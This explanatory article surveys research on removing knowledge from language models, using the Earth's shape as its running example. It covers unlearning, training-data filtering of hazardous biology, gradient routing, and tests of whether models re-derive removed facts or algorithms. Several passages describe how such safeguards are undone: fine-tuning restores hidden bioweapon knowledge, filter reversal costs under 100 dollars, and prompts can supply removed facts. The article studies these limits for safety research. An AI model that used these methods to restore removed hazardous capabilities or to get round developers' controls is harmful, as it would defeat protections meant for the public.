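The edit hardly changed the model's recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, but it cut recall of companies' chief executives by 78 per cent. The roundness of the Earth must be among the most widely used facts in the training text, so this method would probably remove thousands of obscure facts before that one. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back even the passages that the model stopped reciting.

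### Which documents teach a fact or a method

Facts and methods also seem to come from different parts of the training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Retraining the model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so they approximated the result with

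influence of document x = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where ∇f is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. This is again a measure of the overlap between two gradients, adjusted for curvature. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Missing answers don't fully explain the low figures for mathematics, because the researchers found documents containing an intermediate result for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and these weren't among the most influential.

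Documents that explained a method had more influence on the mathematical answers. Some questions asked for the slope of a line, which is the closest the study came to trigonometry because slope is the tangent of the line's angle. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. Documents with a formula or a few lines of code for calculating a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

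The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the most influential ones may have been missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. Their study also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds some support from a different kind of experiment. Models that trained first on abstract procedures then learned language, code and mathematics better, so a model can evidently pick up useful methods from data that contains no facts about the world. But a model that learns two things from different documents may still store them in the same weights.

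### Evidence for and against a split

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried to separate factual recall from reasoning by disabling parts of a model with 7 billion weights. Disabling the parts most active in recall cut recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent. Disabling those most active in reasoning cut reasoning by 14 per cent and recall by 3 per cent. The test had only 30 questions of each kind, so a loss of 15 per cent is four or five questions. Most of the recall also survived without the parts thought to produce it.

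A model's mathematical ability may be easier to damage than its factual recall. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that mathematics depended heavily on a few of them, while factual recall had no such critical layers. An imprecise attempt to remove a fact could therefore ruin the model's mathematical ability before it removes the fact.

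A model can also store the same fact separately for different kinds of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the few neurons and other components that a model needs to answer one kind of question about one fact. Disabling these components for facts about countries' official languages cut accuracy on the chosen kind of question by between 29 and 89 per cent. Accuracy on other kinds of question about the same fact, and on other facts, changed by no more than 8 per cent. The kinds of question included two-step problems, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. When the model could write out its reasoning, it recovered much of the lost accuracy, apparently by using the components for other kinds of question. An engineer who removes a direct answer may therefore leave intact the copy of the fact that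 the model uses in reasoning.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts even when a question needs no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models could answer some simple factual questions only if they first wrote out intermediate text, partly because writing related facts helped them recall the right one. Memorised answers can also depend on reasoning. *Reason to Rote* studied models that had memorised wrong answers to some addition problems. The models still calculated the intermediate results before giving the memorised answers, and interfering with those calculations disrupted the answers too.

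These results best fit the view that facts and reasoning are partly separate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared 24 sets of questions and found different internal patterns for questions that rely mainly on knowledge and questions that rely mainly on reasoning. They treat knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both.

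### A birthplace, the Earth's shape and trigonometry

An engineer could probably remove an obscure person's birthplace with little damage to the model. Few documents state it and few other tasks use it, so its gradient should overlap little with those of useful skills. The forget set would still need many kinds of questions, including some that use the birthplace as a step in a longer problem.

None of these studies measured the overlap for the Earth's shape, and it probably depends on how the model is using the fact. Completing the sentence "The Earth is round" may have little in common with solving triangles, but calculating flight distances or satellite orbits should overlap with the fact much more, because both depend on the Earth's curvature. An engineer could check this on an open model before changing any weights by comparing the gradient for questions about the Earth's shape with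 the gradients for trigonometry, navigation and astronomy problems.

Removing a model's belief about the Earth's shape would do less damage if the model stores facts and reasoning with little overlap, but the model could then use its intact trigonometry to work out the shape again. More overlap might make that harder, but only because removing the belief would also damage the science that the developer wanted to keep.

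If trigonometry resembles the slope questions, it would be hard to remove completely, because many documents teach the method and no single answer contains it. It could still be easy to damage. The curvature edit targeted memorised text, but it also lowered the model's score on school mathematics by a third while leaving its logic intact. A developer who wants to keep trigonometry would therefore have to check the model's final numbers as well as its reasoning.

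## Does leaving a subject out of the training data work better?

With data filtering, developers don't have to separate a fact from weights that the model also uses for other things. They score each piece of text by how likely it is to concern the subject, remove or hide whatever scores above a chosen threshold, and train a new model on the rest. The simplest filter uses only dates. It removes everything written after a chosen year, and a model trained on what remains is called a vintage language model.

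### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could prevent them from learning biology related to bioweapons. They had an AI model list the characteristic terms in 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version of the filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second AI model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and put back those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96 per cent.

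Even with the second check, a filter like this removes a lot of ordinary science. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checking model caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It therefore flagged about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right, so they dropped the ones that other AI models could answer from the options alone. In a harder test, where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly lowered their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense, which included high-school and college biology.

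The missing biology was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged. By contrast, training on school mathematics had restored most of the biology that RMU had hidden.

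A similar experiment at Anthropic had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model they describe only as medium-sized. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would give 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's small margin over chance. Scores for ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. When the researchers made the filter stricter, scores for chemistry and biology fell most.

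Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still be a poor filter. Their best classifier on artificial test documents was a large model they had instructed to flag dangerous content. When they used it as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter.

### Filtering single words

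Dropping whole documents discards useful text when the unwanted material is only a passing remark. An article about growing vegetables without soil might mention *E. coli* once, and a document filter must keep or drop the whole article. But a model can learn a surprising amount from passing remarks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from bits of it quoted in English documents.

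In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data token by token. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. To label tokens, they used a tool that splits another model's internal signals into separate features, and marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training text. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" might refer to an infection or a computer program.

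They handled the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect of filtering as

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

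For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The change in the models' predictions was less dramatic, because predictions improve slowly as computing increases. But the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them answered a question about bone cysts by saying they were a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences.

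Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU to bring the largest models' predictions of medical text back to normal. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. After training to refuse medical questions, the models filtered by token removal refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model that had never read about the Earth's shape might detect the gap in a similar way, though a missing conclusion is probably harder to detect than an unfamiliar word.

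### What happens as models grow

Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models. The slowdown is the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, which can widen even while the filtered model gets better at the forbidden subject. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a missing belief to become harder to keep out as an AI gets more capable.

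Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They then used the models to predict how mutations affect a protein, and compared the predicted ranking with laboratory results.

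From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, despite training on no proteins labelled as viral. On other proteins they improved 99 per cent as much. Some of the improvement on viral proteins may have come from similar non-viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in.

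The damage also varied between virus families. The filter greatly reduced the largest model's accuracy on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed it on the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models had been best at predicting retroviral protein sequences, so accuracy could fall further there.

Maiwald and colleagues undid the filter by training the models on the missing proteins. Larger models took more computing to restore, but even the largest cost no more than about 80 dollars. Maiwald's team estimates that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is getting that text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. That obstacle wouldn't exist for the Earth's shape, because text about it is easy to find.

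### Filters in released models

Developers say little about the filters they use. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data of its open-weights model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the documents published with new models still often leave out how much data the developers removed.

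The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about the kinds of text removed. The language model's developers filtered out duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and they plan to add detection tailored to individual harms. Biology models have more targeted filters. Maiwald and colleagues note that the genome model Evo 2 had no training data from viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

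These filters all remove a field or category of text, and none is meant to hide one conclusion while keeping the science that supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Steering a subject into weights that can be deleted

The model learns as usual from any document the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to limit this damage. The model trains on the unwanted subject too, but the training pushes what it learns about that subject into a small set of reserved weights, which the developers delete afterwards.

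Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads in each layer, the components that carry information between words, and 64 of its 4,096 neurons. What happened in training depended on the label of the text:

- Text labelled as unwanted changed only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as wanted, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
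- Text without a label could change all the weights.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

This can work even with poor labels, because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject tends to change the reserved weights most. Shilov and colleagues tested it by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

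They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the articles labelled as biology (the weak filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter).

| Method | Biology left in the model | Medicine, chemistry and environmental science left | Steps of further training to restore biology |
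|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Most | Most | 325 |
| Strict filter | Less | Least | 350 |
| Gradient routing | Least | In between | 350 |

RMU lasted only 50 steps. The researchers also compared the models' losses on biology and on other subjects throughout training. When the models were equally good at other subjects, the one with gradient routing was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general knowledge. Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering because the labels contain mistakes, and Shilov and colleagues don't expect it to beat a perfect filter.

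In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled up a related method to 5 billion weights. They used a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module gave nearly the same result as training a separate model on filtered data, and as with filtering, the effect on the removed subject grew with the size of the model. A developer could keep the virology module for vetted researchers and remove it for everyone else. Supporting five such versions cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

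It is much less clear what would go into a module for the Earth's shape. Training on unlabelled text about flights and satellites might store the Earth's curvature in the module, and deleting the module would then damage navigation and orbital calculations. If the curvature were stored in the rest of the model instead, deleting the module would not remove it. Virology and Lisp code are easier to separate because most other text does not depend on them.

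### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model trained without any text on a subject can still use information about it from a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could supply the abstract without the user's help.

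Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the internal signals for dangerous text much as RMU does, stopped the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers also trained the models further on hazardous biology. It would be an awkward way to remove a belief about the Earth's shape in any case, because a model that can't use a passage about shadows and distances wouldn't help an astronomer much.

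These questions tested reading comprehension, since each answer was in the abstract. Working out the Earth's shape from noon shadows would be harder than finding an answer in a text. But data filtering is attractive here mainly because it leaves the model with the trigonometry needed to work it out.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts the general point in mathematical form. If a filter removes every harmful example, then

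I(D; Θ) = 0

where D is the set of removed examples, Θ is the trained weights, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The weights then contain no trace of those particular examples. They can still support the harmful task, because the model may have learned what it needs from safe data.

### Naming a city from its distances

A model may also work out the missing fact during training, before any user gives it a hint. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short exchanges about the distance or direction between one of these cities and a city called by its real name. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

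No single exchange is enough to identify the city. A distance from Sydney places the city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney, a distance from a second city narrows this to two possible points, and a third usually shows which is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't guess from a nearby city, and added random errors to the distances so that it couldn't match them with memorised figures.

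The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 in this way and then asked questions unlike anything in the training exchanges, without letting the models write out any reasoning. When asked which city a label such as City 50337 stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, averaged over the five cities. They could also use what they had inferred to choose a typical food of the city, assigning the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

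The models seem to have worked out the cities during training. A GPT-3.5 without this training essentially failed when the researchers included as many as 200 of the exchanges in its prompt and again allowed no written reasoning.

The experiment is close to the problem of the Earth's shape, but it was much easier in one respect. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Sydney and hundreds of other cities are, so it only had to add one place to an existing map, whereas a model without the belief that the Earth is round would have to infer that the map itself is wrong.

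Two other tests in *Connecting the Dots* more closely resemble discovering a rule. In one, GPT-3.5 trained on input-output pairs from unnamed functions, such as 5 and 19, and could often write down the definition, here x + 14. It struggled with more complicated functions. In the other, each example came from one of two functions, and nothing in the text hinted that there were functions to find. The models identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly overall. Filtered training data would resemble this harder test, because nothing in an airline timetable is labelled as a clue to an unknown shape.

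GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. Its average error in estimating distances for the unnamed cities was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the two models may differ in more than size.

Work on newer models has mostly tested related abilities. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined two stored facts without writing down the year. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, can chain two or three facts this way, and that they do better if the prompt repeats the question or adds meaningless filler, such as counting to 300. *Out-of-Context Abduction*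 (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later.

These abilities should help a model fill a gap in its training data, but nobody chose the facts in these tests by running a real filter over a real training set. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unsolved the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a practical filter.

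### What would have to go to hide the Earth's shape

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from only a small part of the training data. That description may fit knowledge of how to modify a virus. It fits the sentence "the Earth is round", but not the evidence that the Earth is round.

A filter could start by removing geography textbooks, photographs from space and every mention of a globe. It would then have to remove mentions of time zones, which are also evidence that the Earth is round. A cricket match that starts in the evening in Melbourne can be shown live on breakfast television in London, so the Sun is setting in one city while it rises in the other. On a flat plain with the Sun above it, both cities would have daylight at the same time.

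Flight routes also reveal the Earth's shape. Sydney and Santiago are about 11,300 kilometres apart on the globe, and an airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers that in about 12.5 hours. On the flat map that many flat-Earthers use, with the North Pole at the centre, the distance is about 25,700 kilometres and the flight would take more than 28 hours. The filter would need to remove the timetable, the passengers' blogs and the airline's fuel figures, because each could reveal the shorter distance.

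The filter would also have to remove satellite data, including the tables installers use to set the tilt of a television dish at each latitude. Tide tables are weaker evidence of the planet's shape, but the usual explanation of tides relies on gravity, which pulls anything as massive as the Earth into something close to a ball. To prevent that inference, the filter would have to remove gravity and most of astronomy with it.

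Even spectroscopy contains clues to the Earth's shape. Astronomers measure a star's speed from small shifts in the wavelengths of its light, and they correct for the telescope's own speed as the Earth rotates. That speed is greatest at the equator and falls towards both poles, as it would on a spinning ball, whereas on a spinning disc with the North Pole at its centre it would keep rising all the way south.

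A classifier trained to recognise statements about the Earth's shape would miss most of the indirect evidence that the Earth is round. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge their classifier is trained to detect. A token filter could hide the word "globe" in an article about air travel but leave the flight times in place.

One suggestion in the online discussion of Soares's essay is to rewrite the data instead of removing it. A second AI would edit all the text and images to fit a flat Earth, or report that this was impossible. For the flight from Sydney to Santiago, it would have to change the duration, the distance or the aircraft's speed. A longer flight would need more fuel than the aircraft can carry, and a faster aircraft would contradict the engineering textbooks.

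O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar on a much smaller scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents on hazardous biology with false information, and mixed the rewrites into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect the false documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess well. They also think rewriting the documents one at a time failed to produce a coherent set of false beliefs. A flat-Earth rewrite would have to keep hundreds of millions of documents consistent.

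In theory, a perfectly consistent version exists. The rewriting AI could keep the flat map with the North Pole at its centre and declare that everything stretches from east to west as it moves south, by a factor of

(d/R) ÷ sin(d/R)

where d is the distance from the North Pole, R is a constant of about 6,370 kilometres, and the sine treats d/R as an angle in radians. In Sydney, a metre rule would grow to 2.6 metres when someone turned it from north–south to east–west. The aircraft to Santiago would stretch as well, and so would arrive on time. With light bending to match, every measurement would come out as it does on the real Earth. But R is the radius of the Earth, and a model that had learned this formula would already know the geometry of a sphere under another name.

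## Do AI systems rediscover what was taken from them?

A filter would leave a model with many clues to the Earth's shape, and the model might infer the shape from them. One way to test this is to remove a result from a model and see whether the model can derive it again. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed this experiment as a test of reasoning. When a language model proves a theorem, it's hard to tell whether it reasoned its way to the proof or had read a similar one. If the theorem has first been removed from the model, a new proof is better evidence of reasoning. Yang would therefore count re-derivation as a success, while a developer who wants a belief to stay gone would count it as a failure.

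### How far back to cut

The experimenter first lists everything that leads to the chosen result, which Yang calls its forget-closure. This includes every wording of the result, its proofs, the smaller results that imply it and the longer chains of reasoning that end in it. The model unlearns the whole list, then tries to derive the result using a set of permitted axioms and tools. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests determines whether it succeeded.

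It is hard to decide where the list of material to remove should end. It can't include everything that leads to the theorem, because the axioms do too, and no model could pass without them. If the experimenter removes only the theorem and its paraphrases, the model might need just one easy step to recover it. If the experimenter also removes every useful intermediate result, the model has to rebuild part of a field. The same choice arises with the Earth's shape. A model that keeps a table of distances and the formula for distances on a sphere has almost nothing left to discover, while one that keeps only plane geometry has a lot.

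Yang ran no experiments, but suggested starting with mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer.

### Reinventing twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version of this test on 20 classic algorithms. Three of them show the range of difficulty:

- Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. It repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller.
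- Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, by always dealing next with the nearest point it hasn't yet dealt with.
- Strassen's algorithm multiplies two square grids of numbers, called matrices. It splits each into four blocks and multiplies blocks seven times, where the obvious method needs eight. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks cuts the work for an n × n matrix from about n³ steps to about n^2.807.

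The researchers used Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights and two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion, only one of which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They made each model unlearn one algorithm at a time, by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to a question about the algorithm. A second AI model gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

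advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers earn the reward, each of those has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others has about −0.6. At first, though, all 16 answers typically revealed the algorithm, so every reward was 0. No answer was better than average, and the model had nothing to learn from.

The researchers avoided this by asking the original model about algorithms whose names they had replaced with random strings, which it didn't recognise. They put the real name back into these exchanges and trained the model on about 3,000 of them before the reward stage. During that stage, they also began each answer with a claim to remember the algorithm, so that the model couldn't succeed merely by learning to open with a refusal.

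Each unlearned model then got a programming problem with a time limit meant to rule out anything slower than the lost algorithm. The model could run code. After a failed attempt, the same unlearned model acted as a checker and explained what had gone wrong. Each algorithm had 128 trials at each of three levels of help: no hint, a hint about the general approach, and a step-by-step description in words. Each trial lasted at most 20 rounds.

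There were 9 algorithms out of the 20 that none of the three models ever recovered without hints. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for the two models that write out their reasoning.

| Algorithm | Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | Qwen3 | 100.0 | 37.5 | 58.6 | 86.7 |
| | Gemma 4 | 98.4 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
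| Dijkstra | Qwen3 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 70.3 | 85.9 |
| | Gemma 4 | 52.3 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Strassen | Qwen3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| | Gemma 4 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 20 | Qwen3 | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| | Gemma 4 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

The other version of Qwen3 did much worse, recovering Euclid's algorithm in 1.6 per cent of trials without hints and Dijkstra's in 8.6 per cent. It averaged 6.6 per cent over all 20 without hints and 46.6 per cent with step-by-step hints.

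The large gains from step-by-step hints show that the models could still write the programs. But these gains are weak evidence that the models can invent algorithms, because the step-by-step hint for Strassen's algorithm lists all seven multiplications and explains how to combine them. When given only the general hint to look for a way to use fewer than eight multiplications, none of the models found one.

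Harder algorithms were less likely to come back. Zhao and colleagues used the ratings of a programming website as a rough guide to difficulty. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with the easiest ratings, and no model recovered any of the six harder ones. (The other two, including Strassen's, had no rating.)

The exception among the easy algorithms was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a long list. The program keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter is at zero. Before unlearning, both reasoning models managed this in over 95 per cent of trials, but afterwards they never did without hints. The method takes only a few lines of code, but it can still be hard to think of. Eratosthenes's calculation is also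 short, but it only makes sense to someone who has already thought of a round Earth.

### Memory, damage and luck

A model that seems to rediscover an algorithm may not have forgotten it. Zhao and colleagues checked for this with about 50 questions on each algorithm, and on average the three models revealed nothing in 90 to 96 per cent of their answers. The rate was lowest for Dijkstra's algorithm in all three models. Qwen3 (the reasoning version) and Gemma 4 still revealed it in more than a quarter of their answers, so some of their success with it probably came from memory. Gemma 4 also did better at Dijkstra's problem after unlearning than before. Discovery can't explain that improvement, which suggests that the training had changed how the model approached the task.

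The best candidate for real re-derivation is Kadane's algorithm, which finds which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. None of Qwen3's test answers showed any knowledge of the algorithm, yet the model recovered it in 96 per cent of trials. Even this isn't conclusive, because the training rewarded the model for not talking about the algorithm and may only have suppressed its knowledge of it.

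Related knowledge also helped. In one successful trial, Qwen3, which had lost Dijkstra's algorithm, began by saying it gave up. It then submitted a wrong program and one that was too slow, and in the fourth round it came up with the idea of scanning the remaining points for the nearest one. This looks less like discovery given that the same model mentioned Prim's algorithm in other trials. Prim's algorithm links up a network by repeatedly adding the nearest unconnected point, and needs only a small change to become Dijkstra's. Yang's forget-closure would probably have included Prim's algorithm, but Zhao and colleagues aimed only at the target algorithm.

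Failures are ambiguous too, because unlearning damaged the models. On AIME25, a set of hard problems from an American school mathematics competition, Gemma 4 scored 82.2 per cent before unlearning and an average of 68.0 per cent after it. The copy that had unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest cost, scored only 53.3. When that copy fails to reinvent the algorithm, it may be because it has become worse at mathematics. The reasoning version of Qwen3 lost much less, falling from 81.3 to an average of 77.1, so its failures are better evidence. But even before unlearning, it never managed Strassen's algorithm without hints, so the only result worth interpreting on that task is Gemma 4's fall from 60.9 per cent to zero.

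Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent the algorithm, since any leftover memory can only help. That would be right if unlearning only removed knowledge, but it also damages the model, so the true ability could be higher or lower than the measured rate.

An observed success rate of zero can also be due to chance. A model with a 2.3 per cent chance of success in each trial will fail 128 independent trials in a row about one time in twenty. The difference between 2.3 per cent and zero matters little to a researcher studying whether models can invent algorithms, but it should matter to a developer who wants a belief to stay gone, because people put millions of questions to a popular model and it would succeed about once in every 43 attempts.

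Fresh attempts seem to matter more than further rounds within an attempt. The checker's comments raised Qwen3's average recovery rate from 20.5 to 30.1 per cent, and using a stronger model as the checker raised it to 36.6. But Qwen3 recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on the direction a model takes at the start of a trial, and that later rounds mostly refine that direction.

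### Blocking only the name

In a separate experiment with four reasoning models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues left the weights alone and only stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names. For Dijkstra's algorithm on Qwen3, they blocked 42 tokens, which covered misspellings such as "Djikstra" and the names of related methods. Average success across the experiment fell by 23 percentage points.

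Blocking the tokens hardly lowered scores on Euclid's algorithm, but Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights fell from 60.9 per cent to 0.8 per cent on Strassen's algorithm, and from 88 per cent to zero on Pollard's rho, a method for finding factors of large numbers. The models still had all their knowledge of these algorithms, so part of what looks like skill at solving the problem depends on recalling a name. The block itself did some harm, since the same tokens appear in ordinary reasoning, and scores on AIME25 fell by 6 points on average.

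The two larger models lost about a fifth of their success rate, and the two smaller ones lost 28 and 39 per cent. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that stronger models depend less on the name. If so, blocking the words "round" and "globe" would hide less from a strong model than from a weak one.

### Models that stop in the past

A vintage language model is a cleaner test in principle, because the later discovery was never in its weights. Telling a modern model to act as though it knew nothing after a certain year is no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such an instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect.

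Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and tested it on light quanta and relativity, the two major departures from existing physics in the next few years. In any such test, someone has to decide which experimental results to show the model. A person who knows the answer will tend to pick the results that led to it from among all those that puzzled physicists at the time. This choice gives the model a hint, much like the general hints in the algorithm study.

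When talkie appeared in April 2026, it was the largest such model, with 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They want to find out whether models like it can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter or Turing's theory of computing machines. They also quote Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

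Their first results are far more modest. They gave talkie some short programs in Python, a programming language created decades after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood the idea of an inverse. Models of this kind have slowly improved at the task as they have grown.

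The vintage model talkie has some contamination, although Levine and colleagues call such models free of it "by construction". Text from after 1930 slipped through the filter. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws, though with some wrong dates. Transcription can also introduce contamination, and according to *Time Machine Experiments*, the developers avoided modern AI tools for reading the scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into historical text.

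A leak like this is a serious problem for a test of discovery, because one stray page from a 1950s textbook could make a model appear to anticipate quantum mechanics. A filter for the Earth's shape would be much harder to check, because the evidence isn't tied to a date.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage by asking a model about 2,344 dated historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Wrong answers about these events are evidence against a leak only if the model can answer questions about events before the cutoff, since a model that is poor at history in general would also get them wrong.

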